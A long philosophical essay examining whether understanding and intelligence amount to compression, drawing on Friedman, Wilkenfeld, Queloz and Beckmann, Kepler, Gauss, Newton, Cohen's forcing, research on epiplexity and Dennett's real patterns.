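In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) asks how the kinetic theory helps us understand gases. According to the theory, a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use this to derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did only that, Friedman argues, it would replace one unexplained fact with another. But physicists can also derive how fast gases diffuse and how much heat it takes to warm them, so one unexplained fact replaces three. The same laws of mechanics also apply to falling bodies and planets. Friedman concludes that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation.

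It is hard to say what counts as one fact, because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman counts two laws separately if people could have good grounds for accepting one without the other, though he admits he has little to say about what that means. Measuring code length is a simpler solution, since joining four laws with "and" does not make them any shorter, but it requires someone to choose a language.

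Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Newtonian calculations of the paths of Mars and Venus, for example, fill in the same pattern. The best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be strict, because a loose enough pattern would fit any argument.

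Kitcher's theory has trouble with the direction of explanation. Anyone who knows how high the sun is can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. But the height explains the shadow, and not the other way around. The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that Kitcher's theory cannot produce this asymmetry, so unification alone is not enough for explanation.

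### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, claims outright that understanding is compression. The definition compares how well two people understand the same object, which can be anything from a person to a theory, in the same context. One person understands the object better to the extent that they have a representation, and a process for unpacking it, that can generate more information about the object from a shorter description. The description must be accurate. The information must be of a kind that is useful in that context, and some of it must be about what is relevant there.

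Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the student had forgotten one step in the exam, they would not have known how to continue. A logician can produce the same proof while remembering much less. They remember the plan of the proof, the rules of the system and how to argue by induction, and can rebuild the rest.

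Not every way of shortening a proof seems to help people understand it. Wilkenfeld concedes that someone who spotted a run of similar symbols and memorised a rule for them would not understand the proof any better, but replies that people hardly ever store proofs like that, and that the definition is about what people can actually use. This makes the definition depend on a fact about human habits, and some people do use such abbreviations.

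### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann give the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler, who condensed the records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring terms. Both would have compressed them, but only Kepler learned anything about the planets. But taken literally, Wilkenfeld's definition implies that someone who memorised the records in shorthand would understand the planets better than someone who memorised them in full.

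Queloz and Beckmann avoid this result because, on their account, understanding is the mental model that makes prediction possible. Compression follows, since nobody needs to store what they can predict. Suppose it rains every day for exactly six hours in a row, starting and ending on the same day. A record of whether it rained each hour takes 24 bits a day. Someone who knows the pattern only has to record in which of 19 possible hours the rain began, which takes about 4.2 bits. The saving comes from knowing how the weather behaves, so on this account it is only a sign of understanding.

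You can't tell from the size of a saving what kind of knowledge produced it. Suppose each of Brahe's entries gives a planet's name, at eight bits a letter, and its position along the zodiac to the nearest sixtieth of a degree. "Jupiter" takes 56 bits. Only five planets were known, so a shorthand can name each in three bits, which saves 53. The position is one of 21,600 values and takes 14.4 bits. If Kepler's laws predict it to within four sixtieths of a degree, only nine values remain, which take 3.2 bits, so the laws save about 11 bits. The shorthand therefore saves almost five times as much as Kepler's laws on an entry for Jupiter, and more than twice as much on one for Mars, which has the shortest name.

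Queloz and Beckmann respond that every compression exploits some structure, and that the question is what has that structure. Kepler found regularities in how planets move, while the stenographer found them in how Brahe wrote. Even a zip program relies on crude assumptions about which strings will recur. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data by grasping very different things.

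Some philosophers of science doubt that laws compress data at all. *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003) argues that sets of measurements are incompressible because each measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern. But incompressible errors don't make the whole measurement incompressible. In the invented catalogue, the last 3.2 bits of each position may be pure noise, and Kepler's laws still save the other 11 bits. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) makes the more modest claim that the starting conditions of a process are generally incompressible. For example, Kepler's laws don't determine the size of any planet's orbit, so a description that uses the laws has to list each size.

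### Whether more data would favour Kepler

Someone who thinks that understanding is compression can reply that the stenographer wins only because the sample is too small. If we add the records of a hundred other observatories, each with its own notation, the stenographer has to devise a hundred more shorthands, while Kepler's laws work for all of them. If we also add moons, comets, tides and falling bodies, Newton's laws do better than Kepler's. Queloz and Beckmann make this last point themselves, noting that the sum L(M) + L(D|M) favours models with a wider scope when the data come from many domains.

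Wilkenfeld makes a similar reply about a set of 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial describes them more briefly than the quadratic curve with a list of its 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those points. The quadratic curve is better for understanding their place in the wider world, because it generates more accurate information about future data.

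But the extra data have to be of the right kind. More pages of Brahe's records would increase the stenographer's and Kepler's savings in the same proportion. A merchant's account books in Brahe's notation would help only the stenographer. If we put all the data together, the shortest description probably uses both Kepler's laws and a large collection of shorthands, and its length doesn't indicate which of them is about the planets.

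One could pick out Kepler's laws as the part of the description that still saves space when the notation changes. That would define the structure of the domain in terms of compression, and writers who appeal to structure often do something similar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, deny that explanations are merely compressions, giving the example of a zip file, but they define structure as compressibility. Queloz and Beckmann likewise adopt a definition of a pattern as any regularity that allows lossless compression. Appealing to structure therefore adds little to appealing to compression. The choice of domain matters more, because somebody has to decide that the data are the planets' positions and not the marks on Brahe's pages. Wilkenfeld leaves that decision to context.

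For a given subject, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to more data, and Wilkenfeld would rank people in much the same way. They mainly disagree about whether understanding is the model itself, with brevity as its effect, or is having such a brief representation and being able to unpack it.

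A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, so a rule linking the two shortens a record of barometer readings and storms. Friedman uses this kind of case to argue that predicting something is not the same as understanding it. The barometer doesn't cause the storm, and someone who knows only the rule can't explain why storms happen. Records of more storms would add support for the rule without providing that explanation.

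Records of experiments would expose the flaw in a rule that predicts a storm whenever a barometer's needle falls. If people forced the needle down on a hundred fine days, the rule would predict a hundred storms that never came. A model in which low air pressure affects both the needle and the weather would not make that mistake, so it would encode the new data more briefly. Similarly, shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but changing the shadow by moving a lamp does not change the pole. Compression can therefore favour the right causal model if the data include interventions.

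Someone with a good mental model knows what forcing the needle would do even if nobody has ever tried it. This looks like something that compression of the weather record can't supply. A defender of compression can answer that the person learned it from other data, such as experience with clocks and scales whose needles people can push. If so, it is again a larger and more varied body of data that favours the better model. (Researchers have tested a related question by checking whether AI models trained on orbits learn Newton's laws.)

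### One connective and one axiom

Queloz and Beckmann reject the idea that the structure of a notation is always shallow and the structure of the world deep, using an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Ordinary logic has several connectives, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The Sheffer stroke, written ↑, means "not both", so A ↑ B is false only when A and B are both true. This one connective can define all the others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* explains. The table counts letters and connectives but not brackets.

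| Meaning | Usual form | Symbols | With the stroke alone | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not A | ¬A | 2 | A ↑ A | 3 |
| if A then B | A → B | 3 | A ↑ (B ↑ B) | 5 |
| A and B | A ∧ B | 3 | (A ↑ B) ↑ (A ↑ B) | 7 |
| A or B | A ∨ B | 3 | (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B) | 7 |
| A if and only if B | A ↔ B | 3 | (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) | 11 |

Queloz and Beckmann translate the last formula as two "if … then" statements joined with "and", which takes 23 symbols. The table's shorter translation also grows quickly when formulas are nested. For example, (A ↔ B) ↔ C has five symbols in the usual notation but 41 after we apply the table's translation twice, because the translation copies the inner formula three times.

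In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod reduced the axioms as well, to a single formula:

(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E))))

According to *On Nicod's reduction in the number of primitives of logic*, the reduction to this formula covers only the theory of deduction for "elementary" propositions. Queloz and Beckmann's claim that the entire system of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, follows from the formula is therefore too strong. Others have since found a different kind of very short axiom, an equation. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, Wolfram (2018) describes finding a single such axiom in January 2000, after showing that nothing simpler was possible. According to Wolfram Science, a translation of a standard textbook's axioms has 94 strokes, compared with six in the shortest systems.

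Wilkenfeld thinks that for most people a system based on the stroke is a matter of brute memorisation. Queloz and Beckmann use the two-part sum from minimum description length to explain the problem. The stroke shortens L(M) because the model needs only one connective, but it lengthens L(D|M) because ordinary arguments take longer to write. For everyday reasoning, the second effect outweighs the first. A definition of ↔ in terms of the stroke takes 15 symbols, counting the sign that joins its two sides, and saves eight with each use, so two uses save more symbols than the definition adds.

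For someone who studies logic itself, however, the data are the connectives and axioms, and it is a real discovery that one of each is enough. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that finding structure in a notation can be a deep form of understanding too. The example also gives some support to their opponents, because once the data are specified, one can reach the right verdict from the total code length without any further appeal to structure.

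### Why people want short explanations

Prediction alone doesn't require a model to be short. Queloz and Beckmann point out that neural networks and large climate models can predict very well even though they are too complicated for anyone to follow. The limits of human memory rule out models too big to store or use, but they don't explain why people prize a handful of principles that fit on a page. Queloz and Beckmann suggest the reason is partly social.

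People have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. A patient can't follow a doctor's whole career before accepting a diagnosis, and a doctor with a good record in routine cases may not do as well in a difficult one. It is quicker to ask the doctor to explain the diagnosis. Experts therefore benefit from understanding that they can show in a short conversation, and teachers need understanding that they can pass on in limited time. Both are easier when the understanding consists of a few general principles.

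Queloz and Beckmann express this by adding a weight to the usual sum, so that people look for the model that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M).

A λ above 1 means that people care more about a short model than minimum description length requires. Suppose one model takes 100 bits and leaves 1,000 bits of data to record, while another takes 400 bits and leaves 600. With λ = 1, the second model has the lower total, 1,000 against 1,100. With λ = 2, the first does, 1,200 against 1,400. Teaching can produce a λ of 2 if two students each need a copy of the model but can share one copy of the remaining data, because the total then counts the model's bits twice and the data's bits once.

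If this is right, people do not simply minimise description length, because they sometimes accept a longer total in exchange for a shorter model. But the social explanation is still a conjecture. Limited memory and the need to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern also favour short laws, as Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge. Separating these causes would require comparing subjects that people need to explain to others with equally complicated subjects that they don't. Teaching doesn't always favour principles either, since a carpenter can train an apprentice by demonstration and correction without stating any rules.

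### Skill that nobody can put into words

Such skills also support an objection to the whole view. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, could not be reduced to rules. A master craftsman or an experienced judge may likewise understand their work deeply without being able to state any principles. If the deepest understanding cannot be summarized, compression seems to be a feature of textbooks rather than of understanding in general.

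Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model need not be in words. A chess grandmaster's sense of a position shows in the moves, even when the grandmaster can't explain it. They argue that a wise person doesn't store every detail of past dilemmas, and that the ability to handle new ones is evidence of compression. The person's predictions may be about which considerations matter or which response would help, rather than what will happen next. The pressure to state principles is also stronger in some fields than in others, which helps explain why physics has more of them than ethics.

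Skilled people plausibly have models they can't articulate, but if "prediction" covers any sense of what a situation calls for, it is hard to think of a skill that could count against the view. The ability to handle new cases is also weaker evidence than Queloz and Beckmann suggest, given their own distinction between compressing the data and compressing the model. A judge could remember every past case in full and decide each new one by finding the closest match. If the matches are good, the judge can predict how similar cases will turn out, so a record of those cases needs fewer bits. But the judge's own store of knowledge is large and grows with every case.

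## The objection that compression cannot explain how new structure is built

The building objection is that compression needs something to compress, so it can't account for people who make new concepts, methods or problems. Kepler and the stenographer both worked on records that somebody else had made, but much intelligent work starts without such records. An inventor may have only a goal, and a mathematician may have a question that no known method can answer.

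Wang and Ji say that to generate structure, a system has to introduce a category or rule that its earlier framework lacked and explain why the new one organises experience better. One of their examples comes from Jean Piaget's studies of children. Young children think that pouring water from a short cup into a tall one makes more of it, because they judge quantity by height. Wang and Ji argue that these children need a new concept, the conservation of volume, rather than more observations. In another example, a child playing with a ball proposes that hitting the wall should count as two points. The rule doesn't describe any existing game, so it is hard to see what it could compress.

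### Two senses of "compress"

*Compression Presupposes Its Object* draws the central distinction clearly. It is a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text. Its author says AI helped frame and polish the writing but the ideas are human. Anyone can check the distinction without relying on the draft, which is not evidence for anything.

Compressing an object can mean finding a shorter description of it, which requires the object to exist already. It can also mean producing an object from a short program, even an object that never existed before, such as a million digits of π that nobody had yet written down. According to the draft, the intelligence claim fails in either sense, because the first leaves out invention and the second covers far too much. The second sense would include grains of salt and logic gates, which are not intelligent. A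 grain of salt contains about 10¹⁸ atoms in a pattern that takes a line or two to describe, and a logic gate can follow a rule as short as "not both".

The examples of salt and logic gates refute only a careless version of the claim. Franz's argument was about a compressor that works on many kinds of data, and Legg and Hutter's measure adds up success over all computable environments. A crystal forms the same lattice whatever the problem, so it would do badly by both standards. The draft replies that coping with new regularities takes search, and that search is not compression. But by "compression", defenders of the claim usually mean the search for short descriptions of whatever data turn up, so the dispute is mostly about the meaning of that word. The charge that compression leaves out invention is more serious.

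A compressor's output depends on its own assumptions as well as its input, which is why a zip program and a language model shorten the same text by different amounts. The draft tries to prove that charge by arguing that the output depends only on the input, while an inventor contributes something extra. This contrast doesn't work because the draft holds the compressor fixed but lets the inventor vary.

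The mathematics does not separate the two senses either. The equation U(p) = x, from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, holds whether someone had x and searched for the program p, or wrote p and then saw x for the first time. The difference is what the person started with, so the objection has to be tested on actual inventions.

### Gauss's sum

In one story, a teacher told a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss answered 5,050 almost at once. The story is partly legend. The earliest account, which Wolfgang Sartorius von Waltershausen published in 1856, gives neither the numbers nor the method. In the usual version, Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making 50 pairs that each add up to 101.

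Gauss was told to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and he thought of pairing them. The symmetry behind this idea was already in the list, although the draft says that the task did not contain this structure. If you write the list backwards underneath itself, every column adds up to 101. Anyone looking for regularities could have found that, so the case gives the objection little support.

Gauss's pairing does reveal a different problem for compression. It reduces the work of finding the sum but hardly shortens the description, because "add the whole numbers from 1 to n" is already about as short as n(n + 1)/2. For the sum up to 100, one addition, one multiplication and one halving replace 99 additions, and for the sum up to a million the same three steps replace 999,999. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it measures almost none of what Gauss achieved.

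Compressing the results wouldn't yield the pairing either. The sums begin 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, and a program that fits polynomials to data would soon replace a long table of them with the formula. But the only evidence that the formula holds for the next entry would be that it fit the earlier ones, whereas the pairing proves the formula for every n.

### Newton's force

Kepler's third law lets astronomers compare how strongly different bodies attract their satellites. If you divide the cube of a planet's mean distance from the sun by the square of its period, the result is nearly the same for every planet. The same calculation for the moon's orbit around the earth gives a result about 330,000 times smaller. One number for each central body therefore summarises many observations.

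Newton went further by treating that number as a measure of how much matter the body contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, he did not yet have the law of gravity when he wrote the early tract "De Motu", because he had not yet formulated the concept of mass. In *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, he defines the quantity of matter as arising "from its density and bulk conjointly", so air that is twice as dense and fills twice the space has four times the quantity. In his mechanics, this quantity determines both how strongly a body resists a force that changes its motion and how strongly it attracts other bodies. The planets must therefore pull on one another, disturbing one another's motion. Schliesser notes in *Newton's Principia* that people had only speculated about such disturbances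 before Newton treated them quantitatively.

Newton's theory implies that Kepler's ellipses are slightly wrong, so it is not a shorter code for Kepler's laws. A defender of the compression account can reply that the concepts of force and mass shorten the description of a wider body of records, which includes moons and falling bodies. This explains why physicists kept the concepts, but not how anyone came to consider them.

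"Mass" is not a macro either. The word gets its meaning from the laws that use it, so nobody can expand it into older terms as they can expand "w62" into INFORMATION. Ernst Mach complained in the nineteenth century that Newton's definition of mass in terms of density is circular, since density is itself the quantity of matter in a given volume.

Two recent experiments tested whether training a neural network to predict orbits leads it to something like Newton's concept of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already organised its predictions around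 forces should have learned this easily. Instead, the transformer's answers fitted a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newton's forces.

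That last restriction suits Newton's mechanics. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now, so earlier positions add nothing.

Nobody gave the network a formula for force, so training for prediction can produce a concept that its designers did not write in. But people chose the restriction because they knew what Newton had found.

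### Cohen's forcing

The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2019) recounts Kurt Gödel's 1938 proof that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove the hypothesis. In 1963, Paul Cohen used a method called forcing to show that they cannot prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

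In *The Discovery of Forcing*, Cohen (2002) recalls that he first hoped to show that any proof of the hypothesis could be turned into a shorter one, in a loose sense of "shorter", and therefore that no proof existed. This failed, so he turned to models. A model is a collection of objects in which the axioms hold, and one model in which the hypothesis fails shows that the axioms don't imply it. Gödel had built a model out of sets that formulas define step by step. Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem had shown that set theory has models with only countably many members, so someone outside the model could list them all. But John Shepherdson had proved that Gödel's approach, which picks out a smaller model inside a given one, could not show that the hypothesis might fail.

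Cohen enlarged a countable model by adding a new set of whole numbers, a. Some sets encode information that would break the axioms, so a must have no special properties. He decided what would be true of a before a was complete. A condition is a finite list of facts about a, such as "3 is in a" and "7 is not in a". In Cohen's definition, roughly, a condition forces a statement if the statement will hold whatever facts come later. Any condition can be extended to one that settles a given statement. Because the model is countable, one can settle all the statements in turn, and this determines a.

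The set a is new because it differs from every set b in the old model. Take any such b and any condition. The condition involves only finitely many numbers, so we can choose a number n that it doesn't involve. We then extend the condition so that n is in a exactly when n is not in b, which makes a differ from b. Adding enough sets of this kind produces too many real numbers for the continuum hypothesis to hold, though Cohen also had to check that the additions did not change which infinite sets count as larger than others.

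The language of set theory could already express forcing, so the draft's claim that forcing enlarged what mathematicians could express is too strong. Chow (2007), in *A beginner's guide to forcing*, compares the method to enlarging a number system in algebra by adding a new element X, an analogy Cohen himself had in mind. Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, checked the whole independence proof in Lean, using a later version of forcing that Robert Solovay and Dana Scott developed. This version builds up the universe of sets in nearly the usual way, but replaces "true" and "false" with a richer algebra of truth values.

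Forcing therefore has a fairly short description in older terms, but people found that description afterwards. In 1963 Cohen had no body of forcing arguments to shorten, and most of the results that forcing organises came later. nLab quotes Scott's verdict that "Set theory could never be the same after Cohen". Of the three cases, this one is the worst fit for the idea of compressing an existing object. We can't tell from Cohen's memoir whether he was compressing something at the decisive moment, because he writes that such moments seem impossible to dissect in retrospect.

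### Concepts that change with their proofs

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that mathematical concepts often come from attempts to prove something. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, in which the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat.

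Then counterexamples appeared. A cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some mathematicians replied that these were not really polyhedra. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails, here the flattening, and use it to define a new concept, the "simple" polyhedron, for which the proof works. He told the history of uniform convergence, Poincaré's example of a term that saves thought, in much the same way. Philipp Seidel found the condition in 1847 by examining a proof whose theorem had counterexamples.

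This is a problem for the compression account because the thing to compress keeps changing. People decide what counts as a polyhedron while they are looking for the theorem about polyhedra. A defender can reasonably reply that exceptions take up space in a description, so a concept that removes them can shorten the whole. Mathematicians later replaced the 2 in Euler's formula with 2 − 2h for a connected surface with h holes through it, which gives 0 for the picture frame and 2 for each of the hollow cube's two surfaces. Code length can therefore be a reason to prefer one concept over another once somebody has proposed both.

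### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) implies that no learner can build new structure in the sense the objection requires. Fodor held that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it. For example, to learn an invented word that means "green or square", someone has to consider the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or square, so they must already be able to think "green or square". Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a concept they could not already express, and that the basic concepts must be innate. If he was right, every learner only selects from what its inner language can express, as the MDL rule does.

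Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with evidence about counting. Infants can keep track of up to three or four objects and roughly compare larger collections, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Young children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of words with hardly any meaning. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". They then notice that each next word in the list means one more object, and they extend this to the remaining words. On Carey's account, the words in the list are placeholders that the child later fills with meaning, producing a concept that the child's earlier systems could not express.

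In 2006, Lance Rips and colleagues objected to this kind of account because the child's evidence also fits a list that eventually starts again, like the hours on a clock. To extend the pattern correctly, the child must already have some idea that there is always a new next number, which brings back Fodor's point.

Part of the dispute goes away if we distinguish what a language can express from what its user can think of. A programming language can express a test for prime numbers, but someone who has just learned its commands may have no concept of a prime. Fodor's argument is strongest as a claim about what the language can express, while Carey's evidence is about what the user can think of.

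### What search and computation can add

Defenders of compression reply that a search over all programs already includes the programs with new concepts. Solomonoff's mixture gives some weight to a program that uses the concept of mass, even if nobody has thought of it. This reply is hard to reject given the draft's concession that everything worth modelling has a computable generator.

But a program can be on the list and still take too long to find. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, and trying them at a trillion a second would take about 2 × 10⁷⁸ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Solomonoff's theory specifies which programs to prefer but not how a person with limited time could find them, so a program that invents concepts needs some way to narrow the search.

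A second reply is that limited reasoners can gain structure just by computing. In the classical theory this seems impossible. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

so processing adds at most the length of the program and a constant. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. By this measure it learned next to nothing. Mathematicians who reason from axioms learn next to nothing either.

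Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, blame the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing time. They set a time limit T and consider only programs that can calculate the probabilities of the data, and generate samples, within it. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + the average of −log2 P(X),

where |P| is the program's length and X is the data. This is the MDL rule with a deadline. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that such an observer can extract. The other term at the minimum is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

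Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

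- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps merely shift the row. The models learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
- Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Entropy was high and epiplexity low.
- Under rule 54, moving patterns form and collide. The models kept improving as they trained, and epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short, but the models found much to learn only in rule 54. This extra structure depended on the time limit. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as they were given more compute. Past a certain amount of compute, working through the steps one by one became the better method, and epiplexity fell abruptly, because an observer with enough compute to run the rule doesn't need a theory of the moving patterns.

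*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that epiplexity can also collapse when the learner receives the generator's code. But the code helps only if the learner has time to run it. Mathematicians know their axioms, which correspond to the code, but they don't have time to derive every theorem. They can therefore still make gains, like the model with the small budget.

Another experiment comes closer to invention. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from random tables that gave the probability of one symbol following another. They showed a model part of the table and then the sequence. For the hidden part, the model had to estimate probabilities from the symbols it had seen so far. It learned to do this by training to predict, although the program that generated the data contained no such procedure, because it had the whole table. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table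 was hidden than when all or none of it was.

A supporter of the objection can say that the network could already express this procedure, so training only selected it, but by Fodor's argument the same is true of people. A better complaint, noted in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026), is that epiplexity measures how much structure is available to an observer but does not explain how learning reaches it.

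### Which readings the objection defeats

The objection about building new structure refutes the claim that intelligence is compression, which AIXI's need for a separate planner had already weakened for a different reason. A child who makes up a rule for a ball game is not shortening a description of anything. Defenders could widen "compression" to cover any short program that produces something new, but that would also cover the simple process by which salt forms crystals, and they would have to explain why salt is not intelligent.

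The claim that compression is sufficient to explain new structure holds only under certain conditions. One network trained to predict learned a procedure that was absent from the program that generated its data. Another learned to predict orbits accurately, but it did not learn Newton's forces until people changed the information it received. Whether compression builds the right structure therefore depends on the learner's limits and the form of its data, as well as on how much it compresses.

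The three cases are consistent with compression being necessary for building new structure. Gauss used a symmetry, Newton used Kepler's regularities, and Cohen used an analogy with algebra. The draft leaves open whether inventing something involves compression along the way. It offers a possible counterexample, an imaginary agent that stores nothing of its past, reads its surroundings afresh at each step and changes them through its actions. Such an agent might well achieve something. But if it invented a method as elaborate as forcing, it would have to leave itself notes, and notes short enough to be useful would be a compressed record of its work.

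## Whether mathematical structure exists before the definitions that shorten it

Cohen developed forcing in a language that set theorists had used for decades. Whether he discovered or invented it depends on what existed before he wrote his definition. The claim that people search for the parts of formal mathematics that definitions shorten raises the same question, because they can only search for those parts if they already exist.

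One view is that the structure exists before the definitions. Once people choose the axioms and the rules of deduction, everything that follows is fixed, including the length of each theorem's shortest proof and how much a given definition would shorten it. For example, a single proof could have covered both shuffles and remainders long before anyone defined a group. The opposite view is that people partly create the compressible part of mathematics, because they choose the axioms, rules and definitions, and other choices would have made other theorems short. A compromise is that people discover that proofs can be shortened but choose how to shorten them.

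### Counting in twos and tens

The compromise fits numbers very well. With names for the powers of ten, 27 symbols are enough for every number up to 1,998. If we name the powers of two instead, a number needs one symbol for each 1 in its binary form. The smallest number that needs 28 symbols is then 28 ones in binary, which is 2²⁸ − 1, or 268,435,455, so 27 symbols are enough for every number up to 268,435,454.

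Base two needs 27 names to do this, one for each power of two, while base ten needs only three powers of ten for the numbers up to 1,998. A fairer comparison would have both bases cover the same numbers, here everything up to 268,435,454.

| Base | Powers to name | Most symbols any number needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 17 | 35 |
| 10 | 8 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,265 |

If learning a name takes as much effort as writing a symbol, base three requires the least effort of these four, with a total of 52. If learning a name takes five times as much effort, base ten requires the least, with a total of 113. The best base therefore depends on how good the user's memory is.

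But every base makes the reach grow exponentially with the number of symbols, whatever the user is like. This isn't true of every endless list of names. Suppose each name stands for the square of the one before: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. With 27 symbols we can write every number up to 2,302, which is slightly better than base ten. With 100 symbols we get only to 20,990, while base ten gets to nearly 300 billion. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the reach of these names grows no faster than about the cube of the number of symbols, a limit that the people who choose the names can't change.

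### From bases to groups and spaces

The concept of a group partly fits this picture. We can define groups using division instead of multiplication, where a/b means a combined with the inverse of b. The identity is then b/b, the inverse of b is (b/b)/b, and the product ab is a/((b/b)/b). The groups and their theorems stay the same, and only the formulas change length, as they do when we change base. Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann showed in 1952 that a single equation about division is enough to define groups. Barkeshli and colleagues mention that William McCune's program OTTER later found new single axioms for algebraic structures by itself.

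Other changes to a definition alter what it covers. A topological space is a set with enough information about which points are close together to define continuity. In 1914 Felix Hausdorff required any two points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The modern definition drops this condition, so it covers more spaces, including some that algebraic geometers use constantly, but it supports fewer theorems. For example, without the condition, a sequence can converge to two different points.

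Asvin G. (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, credits Alexander Grothendieck with observing that an open set, the basic ingredient of a topology, need not be a subset of the space. Geometers could then use topological methods on objects that seemed to consist of isolated points, and this eventually helped them prove the Weil conjectures about the number of solutions of certain equations.

Barkeshli and colleagues list a series of concepts that shows the same trade-off. The series begins with the magma, a set with any operation that combines two members, and adds the three conditions for a group one at a time. Each condition excludes some examples and makes more theorems provable. Which concept saves the most length depends on the examples and theorems people want to cover.

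So the compromise holds for concepts in a weaker form. How much a definition shortens mathematics is a matter of fact only after someone has specified a language, a penalty for each new name, and the body of mathematics to shorten, which was never in doubt for numbers.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

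Dennett's example is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If random noise has flipped nine dots, we can describe the bars and then list the exceptions, at about ten bits each. This takes about 90 bits plus a short description of the bars. If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, listing the exceptions takes more than 900 bits. But a better code, like the one for the biased coin, needs only about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. If each dot is equally likely to be right or wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett then sees no point in talking about a pattern, even if the program that drew the picture began with perfect bars.

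Dennett argues that naming the whole picture, for example "F", would not shorten descriptions in general. A general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and some of those names would have to be 900 bits long.

By this test, the group concept was a real pattern before anyone defined it. Dennett thinks that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns we miss, and that these patterns "would be there all along". But the same data can contain several real patterns. In another of his examples, Brown and Jones both predict what Ella will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts mostly agree, but sometimes one is right and the other wrong, and each treats their own failures as noise. If they predict equally well in the long run, Dennett holds that both patterns are real and that the choice between them is practical.

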